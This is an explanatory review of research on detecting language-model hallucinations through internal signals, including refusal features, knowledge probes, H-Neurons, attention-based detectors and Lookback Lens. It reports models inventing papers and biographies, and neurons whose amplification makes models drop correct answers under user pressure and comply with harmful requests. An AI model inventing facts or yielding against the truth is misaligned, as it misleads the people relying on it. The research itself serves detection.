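Without the usual chat format, the model behaves like a base model and continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a plausible guess about an unknown person. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. In the graph for this refusal, features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which makes refusal the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and features for known people and known answers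 suppress it, as they do when the question is about Michael Jordan.

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not available. Asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a famous paper, but Karpathy didn't write it. The graph suggests the following sequence:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
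2. Karpathy's name activates several of the features for known people and answers, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's name does.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
4. With the refusal out of the way, the model gives a likely guess, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field.

For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the features in step 2 stayed inactive and the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper. To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the "known" features on the Karpathy prompt, which eventually produced a refusal, and activated them on the Batson prompt, which made the model invent an answer.

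These experiments are good evidence that recognising a name can make the model answer. They don't show that the model had stored none of Karpathy's papers, since it may have stored one and failed to recall it. The explanation is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect.

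### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

Familiarity comes in degrees, and a graded estimate is more useful than a switch. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe, KEEN, to predict what share of common questions about a subject a model will answer correctly. The model reads only "This document describes" and the name. The probe takes the vectors at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, then rescales and averages them into one vector z. Its prediction is

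ŷ = σ(θ·z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to bring ŷ close to the measured accuracy y. For George Washington, y was 0.67, because the model Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions correctly.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on subjects left out of its training data. Across six models, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with measured accuracy. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe detects more than fame. Versions of the probe trained on model-written biographies predicted the share of true claims with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

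With a correlation of 0.68, the probe accounts for a little under half of the variation between subjects. Some of the rest is noise, because five questions measure only roughly what a model knows about someone, so the probe's correlation with the model's actual knowledge is probably somewhat higher.

The probe's score also rises when the model learns about a subject. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. But for 85 of the other subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score hardly moved, from 0.46 to 0.49. When they took the subject's vectors from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its old level. The facts were still in the subject's vectors,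 but the later layers did not extract them.

KEEN thus measures enrichment but not extraction, and gives only one score per subject. As Gottesman and Geva point out, a score of 0.55 for Napoleon wouldn't show that the model can't name the military academy he attended.

### From a familiar name to a particular fact

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared recognising a name with knowing facts about it, using the same names in four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Brzezinka measured how concentrated an MLP layer's activity was in a few neurons just before the answer. This measure separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size, and separated famous from obscure names about as well.

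Accuracy was a different matter. Each model described each athlete five times in one sentence, and another language model graded the descriptions of the famous ones:

| Parameters | Athletes described correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

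Strict grading required five correct answers and counted some cut-off sentences as errors, so it understates what the models know. But many errors were real. The small models typically identified the person and then made up an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

A familiarity score can therefore look like a hallucination detector if the test contains enough invented names. Suppose the largest model gives one answer about each of the 42 famous and 42 invented athletes. Under the strict grades, all 42 answers about invented athletes and 23 about famous ones are false, which leaves 19 true answers. Suppose also that a score assigns the same high risk to every invented name and the same low risk to every famous one. It ranks 42 of the 65 false answers above every true one and ties on the other 23. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is (42 + 11.5)/65,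 or about 0.82, although it contains no information about any particular fact. On the famous athletes alone, its AUROC would be 0.5 because they all get the same score.

When Brzezinka tested only famous athletes, the concentration measure did no better than the entropy of the first answer token. A probe scored 0.93 on the largest model, but its results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds. Semantic entropy scored up to 0.87, although it had been worse than the internal measures at separating famous from invented names.

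Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors directly. In an older Gemma chat model, they compared the features' activity before correct and wrong answers, leaving out refused questions. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.732 on questions about films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it responds to undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. This feature may be closer to a signal that the model doesn't know the answer than to a signal that it doesn't recognize the name. But the questions covered both known and unknown names, so name recognition may again explain part of its success.

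Whether a model invents an answer may depend as much on what the question asks as on the name in it. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) starts from the observation that for some relations, one simple formula roughly converts any subject's vector into the vector of the right kind of answer. It hypothesizes that for these relations, a model can easily produce a plausible value for a subject it has never encountered, such as a constellation for the invented star Bolo-03459, and is less likely to detect the gap in its knowledge. If so, a model could refuse one question about an unknown name and invent an answer to another, and a score based on the name alone could not distinguish the two questions.

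### Familiarity without refusal

Steering experiments on a newer model confirm that familiarity can control refusals. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) took the average vector for famous athletes in Gemma-4-12B, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and steered the model along the difference. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Random vectors of the same length produced no refusals and, at the strengths that mattered, reduced the output to nonsense. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used in the test, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new names, but it is too large for that overlap to explain.

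Most of the models did not act on the signal, however. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes on their internal vectors separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling explains part of this separation, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Gemma-4-12B refused selectively, declining 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a learned caution about biographies. Refusal therefore depends on a model's training as well as on what it recognises, and if a model never refuses, a confident answer does not indicate whether it is familiar with the subject.

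### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from false answers instead of unknown names. They studied six chat models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA ten times. Gao and colleagues kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, leaving out any that the model had declined to answer. For each neuron j in an MLP layer, they computed its contribution to the layer's output:

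cⱼ = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here hⱼ is the vector that neuron j alone would add to the residual stream, h is the layer's whole output, and the bars denote length. The researchers averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer, then trained a classifier on the averages for all neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. The *H-Neurons* (for "hallucination") are the neurons with positive weights, which means that more activity in them predicts a false answer. They made up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

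The table shows the range of accuracy over the six models, on sets where guessing would give about 50%:

| Questions | H-Neurons | Equally many random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The classifier, trained on quiz questions, also worked on biomedical ones without retraining. Its lowest score was 43%, worse than chance, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things.

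Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the chat models' base models. The classifiers still predicted false answers better than chance in all six. Fine-tuning had also changed the weights of these neurons relatively little, so the signal appears to arise during pretraining.

The last experiment multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured the effect in four tests. The models faced questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats, questions accompanied by a misleading text, users who disputed a correct answer, and harmful requests. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant in all four tests, though compliance sometimes fell as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety.

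### Ignorance or willingness to answer

On that interpretation, H-Neurons don't measure what the model knows. The way they were selected doesn't settle whether this is right, because for each consistently false answer in the training set, the model couldn't supply the fact and answered anyway. A neuron could predict such answers by responding to either condition.

The scaling experiment supports the view that these neurons track willingness rather than missing knowledge. A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure already had the fact, and a model that explains how to build a weapon doesn't lack knowledge either. If the neurons only registered missing facts, it would be unclear why scaling them affects these cases. The test on invented things also fits this view. No answer to a question about something invented can be true, so the only right response is to decline or dispute the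 premise. A classifier can therefore do well just by detecting whether the model answered.

"Over-compliance" may be too specific a name, because the neurons also predict errors in base models, which haven't been trained to serve a user. A general push towards a plausible continuation, like the one that led a model to say Michael Batkin plays pickleball, would explain both findings. The test with misleading texts is also ambiguous, because users of retrieval-augmented generation want the model to follow the supplied text.

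A signal for willingness might miss extraction hallucinations, because a model can state a false answer without unusual willingness if it strongly associates that answer with the subject.

### Replications of the H-Neuron results

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma. Using two to nine neurons out of 348,160, they predicted false answers with AUROCs from 0.61 on web searches to 0.97 on biomedical questions. They counted refusals as false answers, so some of this success may come from recognising refusals.

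Cavus and colleagues examined 22 H-Neurons in Gemma 3 and found that 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the classifier had left out. The penalty that pushes weights to zero tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, and when the team repeated the selection on resampled data, they got partly different neurons. The small number of H-Neurons therefore reflects the selection method more than the number of neurons that carry the signal.

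Evidence that the neurons cause false answers is weak. Cavus and colleagues switched them off and compared the result with random neurons from the same layers:

| | Normal accuracy | H-Neurons off | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

They regard the falls in accuracy of 2.4 and 0.9 points as confirming a causal role because both are statistically significant. But turning off random neurons produced more than half of the fall in Gemma 3, and in MedGemma it raised accuracy by twice as much as the fall. Turning off neurons that cause false answers should also raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. A fall could mean that the models refused more often, which would again suggest that the neurons affect willingness to answer.

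Two other attempts found almost no effect. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set the neurons' activity to zero in three models, and the rate of false answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that, on medical questions, the selected neurons changed the output barely more than random ones did.

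These failures count against using H-Neurons to correct false answers. They don't refute Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance, while the later experiments measured whether answers were correct. Making a model less likely to answer can't supply a missing fact, and on multiple-choice questions the model has to choose an option anyway.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested how well detection carries over to other tasks. They trained a classifier on each of six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because the tasks included judging the tone of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a mistake has little in common with a failure to recall a fact. But the AUROC was still only 0.604 when classifiers trained on trivia were tested on school science questions.

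## Attention to the question as a predictor of factual errors

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether a model's attention to the subject of a question predicts whether its answer is right. They named their detector SAT Probe, after satisfying the conditions in a question.

### Questions as sets of constraints

Many questions contain more than one condition. For example, a user might ask for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call each condition a *constraint* and describe it by a pair (C, V). C is the set of tokens that state the condition, such as "Ernest Hemingway", and V is a check that returns 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if it fails at least one check. *The Old Man and the Sea* is by Hemingway but was published in 1952, so it fails the date check. A simple question,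 such as what year Michael Jordan was born, has one constraint, and its tokens are the subject, "Michael Jordan".

The Llama-2 models did better on well-known subjects, with popularity measured by the number of links on the subject's Wikidata page. They did worse when few answers meet all the conditions, for example when few English words start and end with the requested letters.

For questions about basketball players' birth years, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added up the lengths of the vectors that attention carried from the name to the last position. Accuracy rose with this total, though it could have fallen if models had attended more to names they often got wrong. Larger models tended to attend relatively more to the names that they got right and a smaller model got wrong.

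A model's attention to a name partly reflects the person's fame. A regression on the attention weights alone predicted the popularity of players left out of its training data, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. To be useful, an attention-based detector therefore has to predict errors better than a popularity count does.

### From attention weights to a probability

SAT Probe estimates the probability that an answer meets a constraint as

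p = σ(w·A + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For every attention head in every layer, the list A contains the highest attention weight from the last position to any of the constraint's tokens. The list has 1,024 numbers for the smallest Llama-2 model and 5,120 for the largest. The probe uses the highest weight because the constraint's last token isn't always the important one. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre". Logistic regression on labeled answers finds the coefficients w and the constant b, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.

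Suppose that only two heads matter, with coefficients 4 and 2, and that b is −1.5. Suppose also that the same values apply to both constraints in the Hemingway question. If the heads give the author's name weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and give the dates 0.1 and 0.1, the estimates are

author: σ(4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 − 1.5) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

dates: σ(4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 − 1.5) = σ(−0.9) ≈ 0.29

SAT Probe multiplies the two estimates to get the chance that the whole answer is right, which is about 0.24. The separate estimates also show that the date is the likely problem, which the model's single probability for the whole answer can't show.

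Multiplying is correct only if meeting one constraint is independent of meeting the other. In the book questions it isn't, because an invented title fails both. The largest model met the author constraint in 32% of cases and the date constraint in 16%. If these were independent, it would have met both in about 5%, but it did so in well over 10%. The product may still rank answers usefully, but it shouldn't be read as the probability that an answer is right.

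### Results against the model's own confidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested SAT Probe on 10 datasets with over 40,000 prompts, using Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Seven datasets had one constraint per question and covered years of birth, football teams' founding years, film directors, song performers, mother tongues, citizenship and company headquarters. The other three had two constraints and asked for books, Nobel laureates born in a given city, and words with given first and last letters. The main comparison was with the model's *confidence*, the probability it gave to its answer. Averaging the reported AUROCs over the datasets gives:

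| | Confidence | SAT Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| One constraint, 13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| One constraint, 70B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Two constraints, 7B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Two constraints, 13B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Two constraints, 70B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

On average, attention predicts errors about as well as confidence does, and combining the two works better than using either alone. They also fail in different cases. Sometimes a model gives a false answer with high confidence but almost no attention to the subject, so the error can be detected from the attention weights but not from the confidence.

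These averages combine datasets with very different results. Questions about players, teams, films and songs make up about 85% of the prompts. On these, confidence predicted errors better than SAT Probe for every model, and adding attention to confidence raised the average AUROC by less than 0.01 for the two smaller models and about 0.02 for the largest. Most of the benefit of combining attention and confidence comes from the smaller datasets. On citizenship, for example, confidence was close to guessing (AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58), while attention reached 0.71 to 0.78.

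The score of 0.96 to 0.98 on mother tongues looks too good. Accuracy on these questions was 46% to 48% for all three models, whereas accuracy on players' years of birth rose from 18% to 66% with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters should know more people's mother tongues, so something other than knowledge may have decided which answers counted as right. The cause may be the grading, which required an exact match with the reference answer and which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call strict. If so, the probe may have learned to predict errors in the grading.

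Attention captures more than popularity. On the four datasets with popularity counts, SAT Probe predicted errors better than popularity did for every model, usually by a clear margin, though the margin was only 0.01 for football teams in the largest model.

Many of the answers with the lowest risk scores can be wrong even when AUROC is high. On questions about song performers, the smallest model answered 22% correctly, and SAT Probe predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.88. All of the answers in the riskiest fifth were wrong, but so were 38% of those in the safest fifth.

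SAT Probe can also predict errors before the model has finished computing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained versions that used only the attention weights up to some middle layer. For the two smaller models, stopping early saved half the computing time on failed questions in most datasets, with no loss of average performance. For the largest model, the later layers mattered more, and stopping early reduced performance slightly. A system could use this early prediction to decline the question or pass it to a stronger model. Confidence isn't available that early, because it depends on the output of the last layer.

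These results come from separate probes for each kind of question. When one probe covered all seven single-constraint datasets, average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 for the smallest model and from 0.80 to 0.74 for the largest. On questions about football teams, the largest model's shared probe predicted errors less well than popularity did. The shared probe was trained on every kind of question in the test, so this experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a new kind.

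SAT Probe also wasn't compared with probes that read the model's internal vectors. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, provide an indirect comparison on five models. A linear probe on the output of the single best attention head had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a linear probe on the last layer's vector and 0.72 for the entropy of the model's predictions. One head's output is not the same thing as attention to the subject across all heads, so this says little about SAT Probe itself, but it gives no reason to expect attention to beat ordinary probes. (The "attention" in the paper's title belongs to the detector, which uses it to combine vectors from different layers.)

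### Finding the right tokens

SAT Probe requires as input the positions of the tokens that state the constraints. These are easy to identify when researchers generate questions from a template, but a user might ask "Where was she born?" several messages after the name appeared.

Another language model can mark the subject and the requested property in a question, as GPT-4o did for quiz questions in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In a manual check, 99.9% of its subject marks and 95.8% of its property marks were correct. This makes the assumption less of a problem for short factual questions, but it requires running a second model.

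Aggregating attention over all the input tokens would avoid the problem. *The Map of Misbelief* tried this and found it better suited to what it calls intrinsic hallucinations, while sampling methods such as semantic entropy were effective for extrinsic ones, which here means failures of recall. Attention to the whole input may therefore be a poor substitute for attention to the subject when the goal is to detect failures of recall.

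### Why attention to the subject may be weak

The simplest explanation is that the model has little to retrieve. Steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues support this, because the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proposes another explanation, in which the model has the fact but takes a shortcut. For example, it might answer a question about someone's occupation with a common occupation, using only the words that indicate the type of question. The paper calls this *attention imbalance*, meaning that attention goes to general words in the question instead of the specific name. It proves that, in a one-layer transformer, fine-tuning on poorly learned facts contributes to this imbalance. The shortcut can then override facts that the model had memorised.

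A one-layer transformer cannot have separate stages of enrichment and extraction, so the proof shows a possible mechanism, not what happens in a large model. If the mechanism does operate in large models, weak attention to the subject would indicate that the model isn't using a stored fact, though it may still have one. This distinction hardly matters for predicting errors, but it does matter for choosing a remedy, since a model that takes shortcuts might need different training rather than more facts.

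### Evidence from the question and evidence from the answer

SAT Probe reads the model's state just before the answer begins. Most other probes read a vector at the answer itself. That vector contains information from both the question and the answer, and a probe could use either.

Luo and colleagues investigated which of these a probe uses. One of their examples is the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", with a long reply that contains the word "Columbia". They trained linear probes to recognise false answers, then estimated how much each attention link contributed to the probe's verdict:

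S = |A × ∂L/∂A|

A is the attention weight on the link, and L is the probe's loss, which measures its error. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the link were removed. For links that start at the subject and the property, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that only some verdicts depend on the question.

To test this, they stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's subject and property, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called a case *question-anchored* if the probe's classification changed and *answer-anchored* if it stayed the same. The experiment used four collections of questions and 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, chat and reasoning models. The probe's estimate shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly moved in answer-anchored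 ones. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question had little effect on either group.

The labels describe the evidence the probe uses, not how the model arrived at its answer. Even in an answer-anchored case, the model may well have used the question when it wrote "Columbia".

The size of the gap between the groups isn't strong evidence for two mechanisms, because the groups were defined by whether the verdict changed. Dividing any range of reactions into large and small ones would produce a similar gap. The two clusters of link scores and two further experiments are better evidence.

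In the first experiment, Luo and colleagues kept each correct answer but replaced the subject of its question with one from another question, which should make the answer false. If "South Carolina" becomes "Texas", "Columbia" is wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's estimates changed substantially in question-anchored cases but little in answer-anchored ones.

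So in answer-anchored cases, the probe must rely mostly on properties of the answer text, or of the model's representation of it, rather than on whether the answer fits the question. The experiments don't identify these properties, but they could include how common the named thing is or how typical the phrasing is of false answers. Such cues can predict errors within one set of questions but may not carry over to another.

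### The link to popular subjects

Question-anchored cases had much higher accuracy than answer-anchored cases. On PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, they also involved more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's evidence comes from the question when the model has stored the fact, and from the answer when it hasn't.

That conclusion fits well with SAT Probe. If little information flows from an unfamiliar name to the answer, cutting that flow won't change much, and the case will count as answer-anchored. The answer-anchored group may therefore consist largely of the cases that SAT Probe would flag for weak attention.

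Part of the difference in accuracy could also come from how the groups are defined. If hiding the question usually makes the probe judge an answer false, the verdict will change mostly for answers the probe first judged true. A decent probe is usually right about those, so the question-anchored group would contain mostly correct answers, and therefore mostly popular subjects, even if the probe used the same kind of evidence every time. Comparing the groups among answers with the same initial verdict would separate these explanations.

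### Detectors that combine the two

Luo and colleagues found that another probe could predict which group a case belongs to from the model's undisturbed vectors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 for three models. They used the probe's estimate of the probability that a case is question-anchored, π, in two new detectors.

*Mixture-of-Probes* trains one probe on question-anchored cases and one on answer-anchored cases, and weights their estimates by π:

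p = π·p_Q + (1 − π)·p_A

If π is 0.8 and the two probes estimate the risk of a false answer at 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

*Pathway Reweighting* changes the model's attention while the detector reads it. It multiplies the attention weights from the answer to the question by 1 + s, where

s = π·α_Q − (1 − π)·α_A

Training sets the positive numbers α_Q and α_A along with the probe, while the model's weights stay fixed. If both numbers are 0.5, π = 0.9 gives s = 0.4, which raises attention to the question by 40%, while π = 0.1 lowers it by 40%. This adjustment applies only during detection and does not change the answer.

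The table averages the reported AUROCs over six base models. The first column uses the lowest raw score (logit) that the model gave to any token of its answer. This was generally the best of the methods that use only the model's output.

| Questions | Lowest token score | Ordinary probe | Mixture-of-Probes | Pathway Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
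| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On average, Mixture-of-Probes scored about 0.03 higher than the ordinary probe, and Pathway Reweighting scored about 0.05 higher than the ordinary probe. Both gains were consistent across models and collections. The gain from Mixture-of-Probes seems to come from separating the two kinds of case, because a mixture of two ordinary probes scored hardly better than one, and choosing between the specialised probes at random lowered the average to 0.73.

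The evidence for Pathway Reweighting is less clear. The method trains extra parameters for every attention head, so it can fit the data more flexibly than a linear probe can. The comparison did not include a version that rescales attention without using π, so the improvement might come from the rescaling alone. Each detector was also trained and tested on questions from the same collection.

### Attention sinks

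Attention sinks, which attract large weights despite holding little content, complicate any detector based on attention weights. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from the sinks themselves. In a text of T tokens, they define the *sink score* of token i in one head as

sᵢ = (Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + A_T,ᵢ)/(T − i)

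A token's score is roughly the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. The SinkProbe detector sorts the scores in each head, keeps the highest few and feeds them to logistic regression. It doesn't use information about which tokens the scores belong to.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, including two of mathematical word problems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, and it was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In 20 of those 23, its lead over the next method was at most 1.4%, which is usually less than the variation between test runs. The comparison shows that sinks contain about as much information as more complicated measures of attention. It doesn't show that sinks make the best detector, because it didn't include confidence or ordinary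 probes.

The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, usually the marker for the start of the text. The next strongest were often in the generated answer, especially in mathematical problems. Most were special markers, spaces, punctuation or standard phrases that introduce an answer, rather than meaningful words. A few sinks per head were enough for near-best results. In a version that penalized the number of inputs, only 1% to 4% of the scores had nonzero coefficients.

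SinkProbe appears to rely on sinks that, unlike most, add a lot to the residual stream. In the middle layers that mattered most to the probe, attention outputs at the important tokens had larger norms for false answers than for true ones. Some layers didn't follow this pattern. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that these sinks influence the computation, but they stress that their results don't show that sinks cause false answers.

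They also argue that several earlier detectors depended on sinks without their designers intending it. The case is strongest for one that treats attention as a network linking the tokens and computes the network's Laplacian eigenvalues, a standard summary of its structure. Each eigenvalue turns out to be

λᵢ = sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ

which is the sink score minus the attention the token pays to itself. Another detector averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. This falls when tokens attend to a sink instead, so the connection is real but looser. A third method compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text. There, Binkowski and colleagues concede that no formula connects the two measures. They are linked only because the attention weights from each position must add up to 1.

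### Attention as evidence of where an answer came from

The rule that weights add up to 1 also affects SAT Probe, which Binkowski and colleagues didn't analyse. Suppose a head gives the start marker 0.5, the subject 0.25 and the other words 0.25 on one question, and 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on another. The subject gets half of the remaining attention both times, but its weight on the second question is a fifth of what it was on the first. SAT Probe would register weaker attention to the subject, although the weight fell only because the start marker, acting as a sink, took more of the total.

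This may not be a flaw, because a head that finds nothing to retrieve might attend to a sink by default. A strong sink and a weakly attended subject would then be two signs of the same failed retrieval. But a sink could also become stronger for reasons unrelated to the subject. SinkProbe's success on word problems suggests that this happens often, since solving them takes reasoning steps and almost no facts about a named subject.

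A detector can therefore predict errors from attention without measuring which source the model used. High total attention to the prompt is particularly weak evidence that the model used the prompt's content, because much of that attention may go to the start marker and punctuation. This is less of a problem for SAT Probe, which uses only attention to the constraint's tokens, mostly names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried a version that used the lengths of the transferred vectors instead of the attention weights, and it scored about the same.

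Information that flows strongly from the subject can still be wrong, and SAT Probe misses some false answers for which attention to the constraint was not low. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not intervene on attention to test whether increasing it would correct an answer. Showing that a particular answer depended on the subject would require a knockout experiment, which needs at least one extra run per question.

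## Attention to a supplied document and reliance on memory

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model a source besides its memory. A search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and places them in the prompt, and the model should answer from them. The model can make faithfulness errors even when the right answer is in the documents. SAT Probe treats weak attention to the subject as a sign of failed recall. By the same reasoning, weak attention to a document might indicate that the answer departs from it.

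### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested this idea on summaries and on questions that came with documents. While a model writes, each attention head divides its attention between the prompt, which contains the document, and the text generated so far. If A_doc is the head's average weight per prompt token and A_new its average weight per generated token, the *lookback ratio* is

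LR = A_doc / (A_doc + A_new)

Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and the model has written 20. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the prompt and 0.2 to the new text, the averages per token are 0.0016 and 0.01, and the ratio of the first average to their sum is about 0.14. If it gives half to each, the averages are 0.001 and 0.025, and the ratio falls to about 0.04.

Averaging stops a long document from dominating the ratio, but also makes the ratio depend on how much the model has written. After 100 generated tokens, the same split of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.44. A classifier could therefore learn where in an answer errors tend to occur, as well as how much attention the document gets. *LEMON* (2026), which uses attention maps to monitor new models without retraining, describes the first average as covering the whole prompt. Attention to the start marker, which is usually an attention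 sink, then counts as attention to the document.

The detector, Lookback Lens, averages each head's ratio over a passage and feeds the 1,024 averages from Llama-2-7B into a logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 news summaries, about half of them correct, and 2,655 answers to questions, about two thirds of them correct. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgements matched human ones for 97% of the 70 summaries that people checked. The table gives AUROCs for Lookback Lens and for a probe on the vectors at layer 28:

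| Training → test | Marked passages, Lookback Lens | Marked passages, probe | Eight-token chunks, Lookback Lens | Eight-token chunks, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Lookback Lens and the probe transfer to a new task about equally well on marked passages. Chunks are the more realistic test, because in ordinary use nobody has marked where an unsupported passage begins and ends. On chunks, Lookback Lens transfers better than the probe, though its AUROC of 0.66 is weak. The probe's score of 0.97 on chunks within one task is suspiciously high, because it exceeds the probe's score on the cleaner marked passages. Chunks from the same answer may have ended up in both the training and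 test halves.

Chuang and colleagues also applied the detector trained on the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one. Because the models have different numbers of heads, the researchers ran both on the same texts and fitted a linear regression, which needs no new labels, to predict the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked passages from questions, the transferred detector reached 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model. When the task changed as well, it reached 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.84.

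For some heads, the classifier learned that more attention to the model's own text, rather than to the document, predicts a supported passage. Detectors using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, or only the 100 with the most negative, scored 0.73 to 0.75 across tasks, while those using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign scored 0.81 to 0.83. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the answer grounded in the document and others keep it consistent with itself. Adding up attention to the document across all heads would hide this difference.

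The general pattern also appears in attribution scores, not only in raw attention weights. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) uses attribution scores between passages and finds that unsupported passages draw more on the model's preceding text, while supported passages draw more on the document.

The ratios can also be used to select text as the model generates it. Chuang and colleagues sampled eight candidate continuations at a time from the model and kept the one that Lookback Lens scored highest. On a second set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. A classifier that only compares the candidate's text with the document did about as well (59.0%), but it was trained on about 700 times as much data.

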